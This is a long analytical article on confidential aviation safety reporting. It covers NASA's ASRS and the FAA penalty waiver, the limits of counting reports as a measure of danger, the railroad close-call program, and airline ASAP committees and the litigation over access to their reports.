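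The pilots' and controllers' unions, AOPA and the business aircraft operators all objected, as did a consumer group that had no members to protect from the FAA. John O'Donnell, president of the airline pilots' union, said that nobody would describe an incident in detail and then let the FAA build a case from it. He had misread the plan, because the FAA still wouldn't have seen the reports. But John Burton, the California congressman whose House subcommittee oversaw the FAA, thought the misunderstanding was a reason for caution. He asked Bond whether pilots who couldn't tell the two protections apart would keep reporting after losing one.

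Burton's subcommittee held a hearing on April 3, and Burton also reviewed the FAA's figures. In about 28% of the blocked cases, the FAA had failed to ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed, so the waiver applied automatically. In another 40%, Burton found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. NASA's staff sampled the FAA's inquiries from 1978 and found matching reports for 175 of them, fewer than 6%. The waiver shouldn't have applied in 21 of those 175 cases, but the FAA had apparently dropped them anyway.

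Like Bond's, these figures come from people on one side of a dispute, but the two sets are not necessarily inconsistent. Bond counted only airline pilots, who may have been more likely than others to know about the waiver and use it. Losing 116 of 440 cases did weaken enforcement, but the FAA seems to have caused much of that loss itself.

Bond backed down before a second hearing and agreed to work out new terms with the system's advisory committee. From July 1, 1979, the waiver protected only the person who filed. The FAA would finish its investigation and could record a violation, and a previous violation would disqualify the reporter from the waiver. In return, reporters got ten days to file instead of five, and the FAA wrote the ban on using reports into its regulations. Reynard believed the compromise probably saved the system, because keeping the broad waiver would eventually have ended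 both the waiver and the reporting program.

Reports to NASA increased after the change, although opponents had feared they would dry up. John Winant, who chaired the advisory committee, testified that this had happened to the FAA's earlier near-collision program after it withdrew immunity. NASA had been receiving a little over 5,000 reports a year before the change. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* puts the figure at 32,000 a year by 1997, and according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it now generally exceeds 10,000 a month.

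This growth doesn't prove the waiver is unimportant. One report used to protect both pilots in a cockpit, but now each has to file their own. Airlines also send NASA copies of reports they receive from their employees. And Bond's plan to abolish the waiver altogether never took effect.

The experience of air traffic controllers comes closer to testing that plan. By 1997 the FAA's circular excluded them from the waiver, though they could still report to NASA in confidence. They later got their own program, with a promise that they would not be punished for mistakes they reported. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*, found that it brought in far more reports than controllers had historically filed. The program had other new features, so the promise may not explain the whole increase, but the result is consistent with the view that many reports go unwritten when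 confidentiality is the only protection.

### When reporting pays

A simple calculation shows what each protection contributes. Let *p* be the chance that the FAA catches and penalizes a pilot who keeps quiet, *q* the chance of a penalty after reporting, *S* the cost of the penalty and *c* the cost of filing. Looking only at legal self-interest, a pilot should report when

*pS* > *qS* + *c*

Suppose a suspension would cost the pilot $30,000 in lost pay, the FAA catches one violation in ten, and filling in the form takes $50 worth of time. Keeping quiet then has an expected cost of $3,000. Suppose also that the waiver fails one time in five when a pilot needs it, perhaps because the NTSB decides the mistake wasn't inadvertent. These figures are invented to compare four arrangements.

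| Who receives the report | Waiver? | *q* | Expected cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | No | 1 | $30,050 |
| FAA | Yes | 0.2 | $6,050 |
| NASA | No | 0.1 | $3,050 |
| NASA | Yes | 0.02 | $650 |

If the FAA receives the report and offers no waiver, reporting guarantees a penalty. Adding a waiver reduces *q* to the chance that the waiver fails. But the pilot has still told the FAA about something it probably wouldn't have discovered, so reporting makes sense only if the waiver is less likely to fail than the FAA is to catch the pilot without the report. Pilots in 1975 had little faith in the FAA's promise, so by this reasoning they were sensible to ignore it.

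Giving the reports to NASA brings *q* back down to *p*, because the FAA has to find the violation by itself, as it would if the pilot hadn't reported it. This makes reporting safe, but the pilot gets nothing for the $50. Bond proposed roughly this arrangement. With both protections, a pilot faces a penalty only if the FAA discovers the violation and the waiver then fails, which happens one time in fifty, and reporting saves the pilot $2,350.

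The FAA can record a violation against any pilot it catches, whether or not the pilot has filed a report, so the possibility of a recorded violation doesn't affect the choice to file. A violation from the past five years rules out the waiver, so a pilot who has one falls in the third row of the table and has no legal reason to report.

The same is true of a pilot who is sure they won't be caught. On the figures above, filing is not worthwhile if the chance of being caught is below about one in 480. The legal incentive is therefore weakest for the events that the FAA is least likely to hear about otherwise, which are often the ones where it would learn the most from a report.

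Pilots do report such events, partly because they want to make flying safer, which Reynard lists as a separate motive from self-protection. NASA encouraged this motive by sending each reporter a letter of thanks, a newsletter and sometimes a personal note from the analyst. Many pilots also can't tell how likely the FAA is to catch them, and filing an online form is an easy precaution. NASA urges them to file with the slogan "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!"

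Greater surveillance should strengthen the legal motive to file. *Flying* reports that after the FAA began sending pilots warning letters about deviations it would once have let pass, the airline pilots' union advised its members to report even the most minor ones. The magazine's writer expected anxious pilots and a flood of trivial reports. That is a fair worry, because a higher *p* gives people a reason to file but no reason to write anything useful.

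Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modeled a related problem, in which people report their own harmful acts to the authority that enforces the law. They found that self-reporting saves the authority money, because it doesn't have to detect the people who come forward, and that those people face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one. In the example here, the FAA could offer a fixed fine of slightly less than $2,950 to anyone who confessed. Pilots would do a little better by confessing than by keeping quiet, and the expected cost of breaking a rule would barely change.

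NASA's system gives up both the fine and the savings in enforcement. The FAA never learns who reported, so its inspectors still have to find violations, and a pilot who reports pays nothing unless they find the violation and the waiver does not apply. In the example, the expected cost of a violation falls from $3,000 to $650 for a pilot who plans to report it. The FAA accepts this loss of deterrence in exchange for information, a benefit of self-reporting that Kaplow and Shavell do not count. The inadvertence test limits the loss by keeping the full penalty for people who made a choice and might have been deterred.

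## What the NASA reports taught, and how far the effect can be measured

NASA has received more than 2.3 million aviation reports since 1976. In response, airports have moved markings, and the FAA has corrected charts and changed procedures. It is much harder to establish whether the reports prevented accidents.

### Who sends the reports

NASA received roughly 400 reports a month in the early years. Connell's *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting* gives annual totals of 21,022 for 1988 and 34,348 for 1998. The total was 107,879 in 2019. It fell to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and had recovered to 106,087 by 2023, the last full year in the latest Aviation Safety Reporting System program briefing. The trade publication AIN (2025) put the average for 2025 at 11,000 reports a month.

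The mix of reporters has changed too. The table uses single months from three issues of NASA's newsletter for the system: *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), *CALLBACK* (2005) and *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). "General aviation" covers private and most business flying.

| Month | Reports | Airline and air taxi pilots | General aviation pilots | Controllers | Everyone else |
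|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | 2,568 | 71% | 25% | 3% | 1% |
| May 2005 | 3,478 | 69% | 25% | 1% | 5% |
| June 2026 | 11,992 | 48% | 16% | 4% | 32% |

Controllers sent about a third of the reports in the system's first three months. Connell says their numbers were later low because they face different disciplinary measures from pilots and have less reason to use the FAA's waiver. Flight attendants sent very few of the reports in 1996 but 17% of them in June 2026.

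Most of the growth came from reports that airlines collected through their own programs and forwarded to NASA. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, a filing about its reporting forms, NASA estimated that it would receive up to 126,000 aviation reports a year, 107,100 of them from airlines. People would send the other 18,900 directly to NASA, which is fewer than it received in 1988.

Airline employees may prefer to fill in one form instead of two. But many of the reports forwarded to NASA come from the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), where an FAA official sits on the committee that reviews them. The total number of reports NASA receives is therefore poor evidence of how many people will admit mistakes to NASA but not to the FAA, although it seemed to measure this in 1976.

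### What NASA sends out

NASA has no power to fix the hazards reported to it, but by April 2026 it had sent more than 8,150 alerts to the airports, manufacturers and FAA offices that could. Between 2014 and 2023, a quarter of the alerts concerned the condition of airports and about a fifth aircraft systems.

The number of alerts has not grown with the number of reports. Billings recorded 130 alerts in the first three months of operations in 1976, or one for every 11 reports. In June 2026 NASA sent 35, or one for every 343 reports. That is slightly fewer alerts a month than in 1976, from about 25 times as many reports. Many reports describe a crew's own mistake, which leaves nobody to alert. The number of alerts has also varied in recent years. Connell counted only 115 in the 21 months to September 2017, fewer than six a month, when NASA was already receiving nearly 8,000 reports a month.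 Hazards probably didn't become six times as common over the next nine years, so the number of alerts must depend heavily on what the analysts have time for and think worth pursuing.

NASA also keeps track of what happens next. It sent 2,100 alerts from 2007 to 2016 and got 887 replies, about 42%. Of those replies:

- 21% reported action taken because of the alert, and another 12% reported action begun but not finished;
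- 15% said that someone had started to fix the problem before the alert arrived;
- 21% disputed the facts; and
- 13% said there was too little information to act on.

The rest mostly agreed with the alert but saw no problem, could not solve it, or were still investigating. Connell classes 62% of the replies as positive, including replies from people who saw no problem or could not solve it. A stricter count, including only action prompted by the alert, gives about 290 alerts in ten years, or one in seven of those sent. Some recipients may have acted without replying, so the true figure could be higher.

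De-identification probably explains some of the disputes and the complaints about missing information, because an airport manager who doubts an alert can't telephone the pilot. The record was much better in 1976, when recipients answered 108 of the 130 alerts and were acting on 70, but the system was new then and everyone involved was watching it.

The newsletter, CALLBACK, avoids this problem because it goes directly to pilots, who can change their own habits without anyone's permission. NASA has published it every month since 1979, and *CALLBACK* (2026) reports more than 1.5 million reads a year. The August 2026 issue includes a report much like Accascina's. A private pilot flying up the California coast called controllers at least four times without an answer, descended to pass beneath the outer part of Monterey's controlled airspace, and then strayed half a mile into the core for about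 a minute. The pilot accepted the blame for the route but said radio reception south of Carmel had been poor for years, and suggested putting a relay on a ridge.

Researchers have also been able to search the reports themselves since 2006, when NASA put its database online. People had run more than 420,000 searches by April 2026. Before the database went online, researchers had to ask NASA's staff, who still do some searches on request. From 2014 to 2023, the FAA requested 58 searches, airlines 43 and the NTSB 34.

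NASA's own research seems to have slowed. It had published 56 research reports and papers by 1996 and 64 by the end of 2023, which would mean only eight in 27 years if it counted them the same way. Those totals probably leave out some continuing work, such as quarterly reports to the FAA on encounters with other aircraft's wake turbulence, which NASA has studied since 2007. Still, NASA spends about $3 million a year on a contract to process safety reports, or roughly $24 for each one, so it can't study many of them closely.

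### From report to repair

The easiest successes to trace are small. In 2023 NASA received a report about a holding pattern, the oval path that aircraft fly while they wait, at a navigation beacon called Gipper. The FAA compared its charts and found that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the pattern. It promised to correct them by October 5. Pilots and controllers had also worked from different information in the Flight 514 accident, but this time someone noticed the problem before it caused harm.

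In the same year, NASA alerted Los Angeles International Airport to confusing taxiway markings. The airport replied that the area met the standards but agreed that the markings might be hard to see in bad weather. An inspector checking them against the rules would therefore have missed the problem. The airport said it would enlarge a painted X on the closed pavement and move it closer to the runway edge so that nobody would mistake the area for a usable taxiway.

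NASA also claims a part in several larger changes, but its role in them is harder to separate from other causes. It says the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule had considerable input from ASRS. The rule bars airline crews from unnecessary conversation and tasks during taxi, takeoff and landing, and generally below 10,000 feet. But the best-known argument for it was an Eastern Air Lines crash near Charlotte in September 1974, before ASRS existed, in which the crew had been chatting about politics and used cars during the approach. The crash had already shown that such distraction could kill people, though the reports could add evidence that other crews were distracted in the same way.

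The claim that TCAS, the airborne collision-avoidance system, "had ASRS beginnings" is harder to accept. Engineers had been trying to build such a system since the 1950s, after airliners began to collide in midair. Congress required it in 1987, the year after a collision over Cerritos, California, and gave airlines until the end of 1993 to fit it to aircraft with 30 or more passenger seats. ASRS made a clearer contribution once TCAS was in service, when ASRS analysts coded 174 reports to study how the equipment was affecting pilots and controllers.

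### The 737 MAX reports

After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, journalists searched NASA's database and found reports about the aircraft from American pilots. The reports only partly support the impression that the pilots had given a warning that nobody heeded.

The crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on March 10, 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The American reports that attracted the most attention dated from November 2018, between the two crashes.

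In two of those reports, the aircraft pitched down soon after takeoff when the crew engaged the autopilot. The pilots disconnected it and climbed normally. Boeing had designed MCAS to operate only with the autopilot off, so these crews almost certainly met a different problem. A third report did concern MCAS. It came from a captain who had not experienced a malfunction but complained that pilots had not been told enough about the aircraft's systems, and called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient."

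The FAA also did not need these reports to learn of the danger. On November 7, 2018, it had issued an emergency order warning crews that a bad sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down commands, but it let the aircraft keep flying until March 13, 2019. Its mistake was mainly to misjudge how serious a known hazard was. The captain's complaint was still useful, because it showed that at least one experienced pilot thought the new information was inadequate.

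Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual before the first crash, so most airline pilots didn't know it existed and could hardly have reported a concern about it. Reports from operators will generally miss things that only the designers know about.

A case from Teterboro, New Jersey, fits the charge of inaction better. In the August 2026 newsletter, a controller described a jet on an instrument approach to the airport whose path was crossed at the same altitude by an aircraft flying under visual rules and not talking to that controller. Both aircraft took action to get clear. Nothing required such visual traffic to stay away from the approach or call the tower. The controller begged "any entity that cares about safety" to review the approach and wrote that controllers had been complaining about this for years. In 2017 Connell had credited ASRS with drawing the FAA's attention to departures from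 the same airport. The FAA can evidently act on reports about Teterboro, but controllers still found this approach frightening nine years later.

Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness* quotes Billings, who, writing about medicine in 1998, doubted that underreporting was the critical problem, since there were already many signs of failure. He thought people needed to agree on how strong a signal had to be before someone acted on it. The same difficulty arises in aviation, where NASA can pass on the controller's plea, but the FAA decides whether one more report is enough to justify action.

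### Why counting reports doesn't measure danger

Suppose that *N* dangerous events happen in a year and people report a share *r* of them. NASA then receives

*R* = *N* × *r*

reports, but it can observe only *R*. If reports double, flying may have become twice as dangerous, or people may have gone from reporting a fifth of events to reporting two-fifths. NASA gives the example of altitude deviations, in which an aircraft strays from its assigned height. It receives several thousand reports of them a year, which might be more than half of all that occur or only a small fraction.

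The share can change because of something as minor as a new form. NASA introduced a special form for cabin crew in 1997, and its database had 61 incidents reported by cabin crew that year and 388 the next. The danger in airline cabins is unlikely to have risen sixfold in that time. Differences between places are no more reliable. Near midair collisions may seem to cluster in one area only because pilots there are more aware of ASRS.

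Fear of getting caught also changes the share of incidents that pilots report. The detection software that the FAA introduced in air traffic centers in the 1980s could also expose pilots who strayed from an assigned altitude. In a 1987 article, *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting*, Tamuz found that pilots reported more to NASA after the software arrived. The software had made the waiver more valuable to pilots without making them fly worse. NASA's totals fit this account, since intake rose from a little over 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s to 34,481 in 1990. But much else changed over those years, so the totals alone do not show why reporting increased.

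A second source of data can sometimes separate *N* from *r*. In 2010, controllers' reported errors rose by more than half, and Flying suggested that a new policy of not blaming controllers for errors they reported could explain much of the increase. But the FAA's automatic detection system also recorded 39% more errors, according to Jansen (2013), and Jeffrey Guzzetti, the Transportation Department's assistant inspector general for aviation, concluded that part of the rise was real. If the software caught a constant share of all errors, and reported errors rose by exactly half, the share that people reported would have grown by only about 8% (1.50 ÷ 1.39), and most of the increase would have been real. This calculation is rough because the software did not cover every place where controllers could make mistakes.

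There was no such check for a more recent alarm about near collisions. In 2023 The Independent relayed a newspaper analysis of NASA's database, which found about 300 accounts of near collisions involving commercial airlines in the latest 12 months of data, more than twice as many as a decade earlier. NASA's total intake grew by only a third between 2012 and 2022, so a general increase in reporting can't explain all of the rise. The analysis doesn't show whether pilots became more willing to report near collisions in particular or whether more near collisions occurred.

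A fall in reports is equally ambiguous. When fewer violations appeared in ASAP reports from charter and business operators in 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) suggested that operators might be complying better or that fewer people might be taking part. AIN thought lower participation was more likely because reports through other channels remained high. ACSF (2026) later concluded that its data could show where risk was concentrated but not how much it had changed.

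The content of the reports also calls for caution. The FAA points out that flight recorders show even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft drop in turbulence. It says ASRS data should generally not be used for trends, and recommends using it to find hazards that deserve further study. Billings, quoted in Hooey's *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2021), likewise thought the value lay in reading the narratives carefully, and that little could be learned from counting events. For instance, a count might record one smoke warning and one evacuation on an Airbus, but the captain's report to NASA explained that workers had sprayed insecticide in the cargo hold, a routine procedure that nobody had mentioned to the crew.

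### Did it make flying safer?

Supporters of ASRS have often said with great confidence that it makes flying safer. *Early Warning*, an article from the system's twentieth year, says it "helped enormously" to give US airlines the highest safety standards. NASA wrote in its newsletter in 1996 that the system had saved lives "without any doubt." Thirty years later, it wrote more cautiously in the same newsletter that the number of accidents prevented was unknowable. NASA asked for public comments in 2025 and received 640, which were overwhelmingly favorable, but people who use and like a system are the most likely to write in.

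US airline flying became much safer after 1976, but nearly everything else about it changed too, which makes the effect of ASRS hard to measure. Engines became more reliable, and airlines trained crews in better simulators and taught them to question each other's decisions. After several crashes in sudden wind shifts, airports and aircraft got equipment to detect these shifts. TCAS arrived in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Later, airlines began collecting their own employees' reports and analyzing data from routine flights.

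The effect of ASRS cannot be isolated cleanly even for the type of accident that led to it. Within weeks of the crash of Flight 514, the FAA ordered large airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when they are dangerously close to the ground. Airlines had about a year to install it, so the device spread through the fleet just before NASA began accepting reports. A later fall in the number of airliners flown into mountains could be due to the device, the reports or the clearer rules for approaches.

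Other countries might provide a better comparison. Britain started a similar program in 1982, Canada in 1985, Australia in 1988, Japan in 1999 and France in 2000. If confidential reporting prevents accidents, each country's record should improve after its program begins, relative to countries that don't yet have one. But fatal airline accidents are so rare that a small country could go a decade without one by luck. Governments also tend to set up these programs while making other improvements. And when a report to NASA leads a manufacturer to fix an aircraft, passengers in every country benefit, which would hide part of the effect.

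Testing the alerts would be more practical. NASA knows which recipients made a change and which disputed the facts or did not answer. Researchers could compare how often the same problem recurred in each group, using radar data or inspections so that the result did not depend on who chose to report. Recipients that act on alerts may be better run anyway, so a better test would use delays unrelated to safety, such as the wait for the next fixed date on which the FAA publishes new charts. This would measure whether the alerts removed hazards, but researchers would still have to estimate how many of those hazards would have killed anyone.

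Information about near misses may not lead to change without further pressure. Madsen's study, which Claims Journal reported, found that US airlines learned well from accidents but neglected too many near misses. According to Aerossurance, the study found that airlines learned mainly from incidents that reminded them of an earlier accident. Taking a risk without harm could even encourage people to take it again. Georgetown University gives the example of a Boeing 737 that landed at Burbank, California, in March 2000 after a steep, fast approach, went through a metal fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a gas station. Similar approaches had ended safely before, and a crew that made one would have had little reason to think there was anything to report.

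The case for ASRS is therefore strongest for particular hazards, where a report reveals a fault and there is evidence that someone corrected it. It is reasonable to believe that hundreds of such corrections prevented some accidents, but there is no good basis for estimating how many, or how much of the fall in the accident rate is due to ASRS.

### The railroad trial

Railroads offer something closer to a controlled test, because workers can report only if their railroad has agreed to take part. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, began trying the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) in 2007. The early sites were at Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. In 2010 NASA agreed to handle the reports, and it now expects about 4,000 a year.

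C3RS goes further than ASRS in two ways. Its agreements with the railroads protect workers from discipline by their employer as well as from government penalties. And at each railroad, a team of managers, union representatives and FRA staff reviews the reports after NASA has removed the names, then proposes fixes. The information therefore reaches people who can change local practices.

An interim evaluation that the FRA published in 2012 found that derailments had fallen at one of the trial sites. This is more direct evidence than any available for ASRS, because it is based on a count of derailments rather than reports. But it came from a single site, and the sites were not chosen at random. A railroad whose managers and unions can agree to stop punishing mistakes may be about to improve in other ways. The review teams also got managers and workers to solve problems together, which might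 have helped even without confidential reports.

The largest freight railroads were reluctant to give up discipline. Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific left after the trial, and none of the seven largest was taking part in February 2023, when a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The following month all seven promised to join. Talks then stalled because the railroads wanted to be able to discipline workers who repeatedly used the system to escape punishment for the same kind of violation. Bond had made much the same complaint about pilots in 1979. The unions replied that workers would not report if the railroads could still punish them.

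Norfolk Southern began a limited trial in January 2024, covering about 1,000 workers at three locations. Gradual expansion could produce much better evidence if a railroad chose by lottery which yards started first, because the yards still waiting would provide a fair comparison. Derailments are common enough in rail yards that a large railroad might get an answer within a few years.

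## Airline employee reports reviewed with the FAA in the room

Many of the reports that airlines forward to NASA begin in the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). NASA keeps a pilot's identity from the FAA, but in ASAP an FAA inspector reviews the pilot's mistake and helps decide how to respond. In return for the report, the FAA gives up almost every penalty.

American Airlines started the first program with its pilots' union and the FAA in 1994. The current guidance is the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), a circular without the force of law. WYVERN's *ASAP Client Guide* (2026), a handbook for aircraft operators, still lists the circular as the primary reference.

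### The agreement and the committee

An airline that wants a program signs an agreement with the FAA and usually a union. Each agreement covers a particular group of employees, such as pilots, mechanics, flight attendants or dispatchers (who plan and monitor flights from the ground). Employees send their reports to a program manager, normally an airline employee, who passes them to an event review committee. The committee consists of an airline manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector.

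The committee decides whether to accept each report, looks into what happened and chooses a corrective action. It can interview the people involved, whereas NASA's analysts can only telephone the person who wrote the report. Its decisions require consensus, which the FAA defines as every member finding a decision acceptable, even if some don't think it is the best one. Their bosses are not supposed to overrule them. If the members can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA inspector alone decides whether to accept the report.

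Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee who sent it. The committee may still require training or counseling, which should stay out of the employee's personnel file. An employee who doesn't complete it satisfactorily loses the protection, and the inspector refers the event to another FAA office.

The committee has less power over the airline. It can recommend a change to a manual or a training course, but the airline may decline as long as the program manager records the reason. In an FAA survey for fiscal year 2006, four of twelve respondents from pilot committees said their airline had not carried out some of their committee's recommendations.

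In a December notice, the FAA (2018) made its inspectors' attendance optional at some review meetings. Under the 2020 circular, the inspector must attend when a report involves a broken rule, reckless conduct or a medical problem, but can skip a meeting about, for example, a confusing sign. The inspector still sees the reports beforehand and the minutes afterward.

### What the committee rejects

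The committee must reject reports of reckless or intentional violations, except in some emergencies. It also rejects reports of events outside the employee's job, and it may reject a report of a repeated mistake that it has already tried to correct. It rejects any report that appears to involve what the FAA calls the "Big Five": criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification.

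The circular defines intentional conduct as knowingly breaking a rule. This is much more generous than the test for NASA's penalty waiver, which Fausak failed despite believing the flight was legal. If an airline pilot skips a check because it has never revealed a problem, ASAP should accept the report unless the pilot knew that a rule required the check or the committee considers the omission reckless. ASAP can therefore protect people who report some of the bad habits that the NASA waiver covers least reliably.

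If a report is rejected because the event involved one of the Big Five, the FAA and the airline can both use the whole report against the person who wrote it. If it is rejected for another reason, neither may use the text as evidence, but the inspector gives another FAA office the date, place, flight number, aircraft and apparent violation, which NASA would not have passed on. That office can then look for its own evidence.

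A report can also expose a colleague. If a first officer's report suggests that the captain broke a rule, the committee may invite the captain to file a report too. A captain who ignores the invitation faces a referral to the FAA. If the first officer had reported to NASA instead, an analyst would have removed the captain's name before the FAA could see it.

### Events that nobody else noticed

The FAA calls a report "sole-source" when all the available evidence of the event comes from ASAP. A crew's report that it drifted above its assigned altitude is sole-source if the crew corrected the mistake before anyone else noticed, but not if a controller had already reported the deviation.

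In 2009, the FAA closed an accepted report without action if the report was its only evidence, but sent a warning notice or a letter of correction if it had other evidence. It stopped sending these for accepted reports in October 2015, so an accepted report now brings no FAA action in either case.

Programs once expected employees to report within 24 hours, which worked well for flight operations, according to AIN (2017). The committee can now accept a late report if doing so would serve safety, and it disregards lateness when the report is sole-source. That makes sense, because the FAA learns of an event it would otherwise have missed.

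Whether a report is sole-source matters most when an airline wants to discipline an employee. The airline may not base discipline on an accepted ASAP report, but it may use information it obtained independently, and it has none if the report is sole-source.

### One mistake, reported twice

Suppose a controller clears an airline crew to climb to 10,000 feet, but the crew hears 11,000 and climbs there. The controller notices and reports it. Each pilot can write to NASA's ASRS, the airline's ASAP or both.

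| | ASRS | ASAP |
|---|---|---|
| Who may learn the pilot's name | NASA's analysts, until they return the identification strip | The program manager, and sometimes the committee |
| What can change | NASA can alert the FAA or another body, and publish the account without names | The committee can retrain the crew and recommend changes to the airline |
| How soon | Analysts read the report within five working days, but may not study it further | The committee may take it up within about a week, though some inspectors have waited longer for reports |
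| FAA penalty | The FAA can record a violation, but waives the suspension if the pilot meets its conditions | None if the committee accepts the report |
| Employer discipline | NASA does not identify the pilot to the airline | Possible if the airline has its own evidence |

Committees often work from reports without names, but this offers limited privacy because anyone with the flight number and crew roster can work out who was flying. A pilot who uses ASAP has to trust the committee members not to misuse what they know.

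The two programs also help uncover different problems. An airline's committee might discover that its crews are reading checklists when they should be listening to the radio, and change the procedure. NASA might receive similar accounts from several airlines and realize that controllers are giving confusing instructions.

Pilots have good legal reasons to report to both NASA and ASAP. The ASAP committee might reject a report after NASA's ten-day deadline has passed, when it is too late to apply for the waiver. Under the earlier example's invented figures (a $30,000 suspension, $50 to file and a waiver that fails one time in five), reporting only to NASA has an expected cost of $6,050 if the FAA already knows about the event. Reporting only to ASAP has an expected cost of $650 if the committee rejects one report in fifty and every rejection leads to a suspension. Adding a NASA report costs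 another $50 and may save the pilot from a suspension if the committee rejects the ASAP report, although reckless conduct would probably defeat both protections.

If the FAA has only a one-in-ten chance of discovering an event, reporting it to NASA alone also costs $650. ASAP is then riskier if the committee rejects more than one report in fifty. The inspector's presence is therefore a serious drawback for mistakes the FAA is unlikely to discover, but much less of one when the FAA already has the facts.

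Airlines also send some ASAP reports to NASA themselves. By 1996, American was sending copies with the names of the pilot and airline removed. In 2009, the FAA said that at least 60% of the reports NASA received from airline employees were also ASAP reports.

### When the airline disciplines the pilot

The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's license, but not that the pilot will keep their job. Between 2006 and 2008, disagreements over job protection ended reporting programs for pilots at four airlines.

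Delta's pilots left the airline's safety reporting program in December 2006. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), their union objected to extra "check rides," in which an instructor tests a pilot's flying. Delta's managers said the union wanted the company to leave pilots alone once they had reported, and that it considered even interviews inappropriate. Many pilots saw check rides as punishment, even though the airline could call them a safety measure.

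American and the union could not agree on how far to limit discipline when the airline learned of an event from a source other than the pilot's report. A union official quoted by NBC DFW said "discipline for inadvertent safety events must stop." The airline replied that it had preferred to keep the existing terms and that the union had refused to extend them. The program ended in October 2008, after 14 years. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines' Safety Program Demise* (2008) blamed distrust between the two sides during contract negotiations.

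Reporting programs for pilots at Comair and US Airways lapsed at around the same time. AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009) explains that under FAA rules, every program expired after two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to renew it. Billy Nolen, a safety manager at American, thought the problems probably wouldn't have come up without the renewal requirement. Rory Kay, safety chairman of the pilots' union ALPA, defended renewals, saying the programs depended on trust, which had to be rebuilt as people changed jobs.

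Nolen was probably right that the deadline turned a dispute into a shutdown. But the deadline didn't cause the dispute, and making the programs permanent would not have stopped pilots from withholding reports if they thought the company would punish them.

The FAA pressed the airlines and unions to settle. Delta's pilots returned in January 2009 under a revised program similar to the one at Northwest, which Delta had acquired. American and its union signed a new agreement, which FlightGlobal reported still needed FAA approval. In *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009), the Flight Safety Foundation welcomed the return of American's program in March, describing it as the last of the big programs to come back. US Airways had also restored its program by May.

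That June, American's mechanics renewed their own program with "just culture" provisions for the first time, according to American Airlines (2009). In a just culture, employers generally don't punish unintentional errors but may punish worse conduct, so the term is helpful only if employers and employees agree on which conduct is worse.

AIN's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program* (2010) reports that the mechanics' union accused both the airline and the FAA of punitive action. The following spring, Air Wisconsin pilots withdrew from their program after a crew accidentally entered restricted airspace over Washington. According to AIN's *Air Wisconsin Pilots Opt Out of Asap* (2011), their union objected to what it called the first officer's forced resignation.

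The FAA has since removed the expiry date, so programs continue indefinitely, with a review every two years. Any party can still withdraw at any time, but a withdrawal doesn't affect reports that the committee is already handling. The 2020 circular also preserves the airline's right to discipline employees on independent evidence, which American and its pilots had fought over.

### When crash victims' lawyers ask for the reports

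People who sue an airline after a crash often need to show that it knew about a danger beforehand. ASAP reports might prove this, since employees file them to tell the airline about dangers. Two federal judges ruled differently on whether plaintiffs' lawyers could have the reports.

American Airlines Flight 965 crashed near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 people. In the litigation that followed, American refused to hand over 23 ASAP documents, arguing that they were confidential self-criticism. District Judge Marcus (1997), in *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995*, rejected that argument because the protection was for internal reviews and American had shared the documents with the FAA and a union.

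But Marcus created a new, limited privilege for ASAP material. He reasoned that pilots would be less candid if opposing lawyers might use their reports, even with the names removed. Without confidentiality, many of the reports wouldn't exist, so the victims' lawyers might lose little evidence under the privilege. He expected regulators, controllers or the airline to have recorded the more serious errors elsewhere.

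Marcus did not make the privilege absolute. Earlier reports might show that American had known of hazards around Cali, and that knowledge could be vital to a claim of willful misconduct. The lawyers could still get the documents if they showed a specific need and couldn't find the information anywhere else. He admitted that showing this need would be difficult for people who hadn't seen the documents, and ordered American to give the documents to the court so that he could review them if necessary.

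In August 2006, a Comair jet tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 of the 50 people on board. The victims' lawyers wanted Comair's ASAP reports to find out whether its managers had known of unsafe conditions they could have corrected (AeroSafety World, 2008). Comair warned that the program would "wither and die" if it had to release the reports. The FAA, Southwest Airlines and a pilots' union supported Comair, according to Claims Journal.

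District Judge Forester (2008), in *In re Air Crash at Lexington, Kentucky, August 27, 2006*, upheld a magistrate's order for Comair to hand over the reports. Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) summarizes his reasoning. Congress had protected voluntary safety reports from release to the public, but it hadn't created a privilege that would keep them from people suing an airline. The FAA's own regulations allowed disclosure under a court order, and the lawyers would have to keep the reports confidential. If disclosure endangered safety, Forester wrote, Comair should ask Congress or the FAA to change the rules. He gave the Cali decision little weight because Marcus had issued it before the FAA adopted those regulations.

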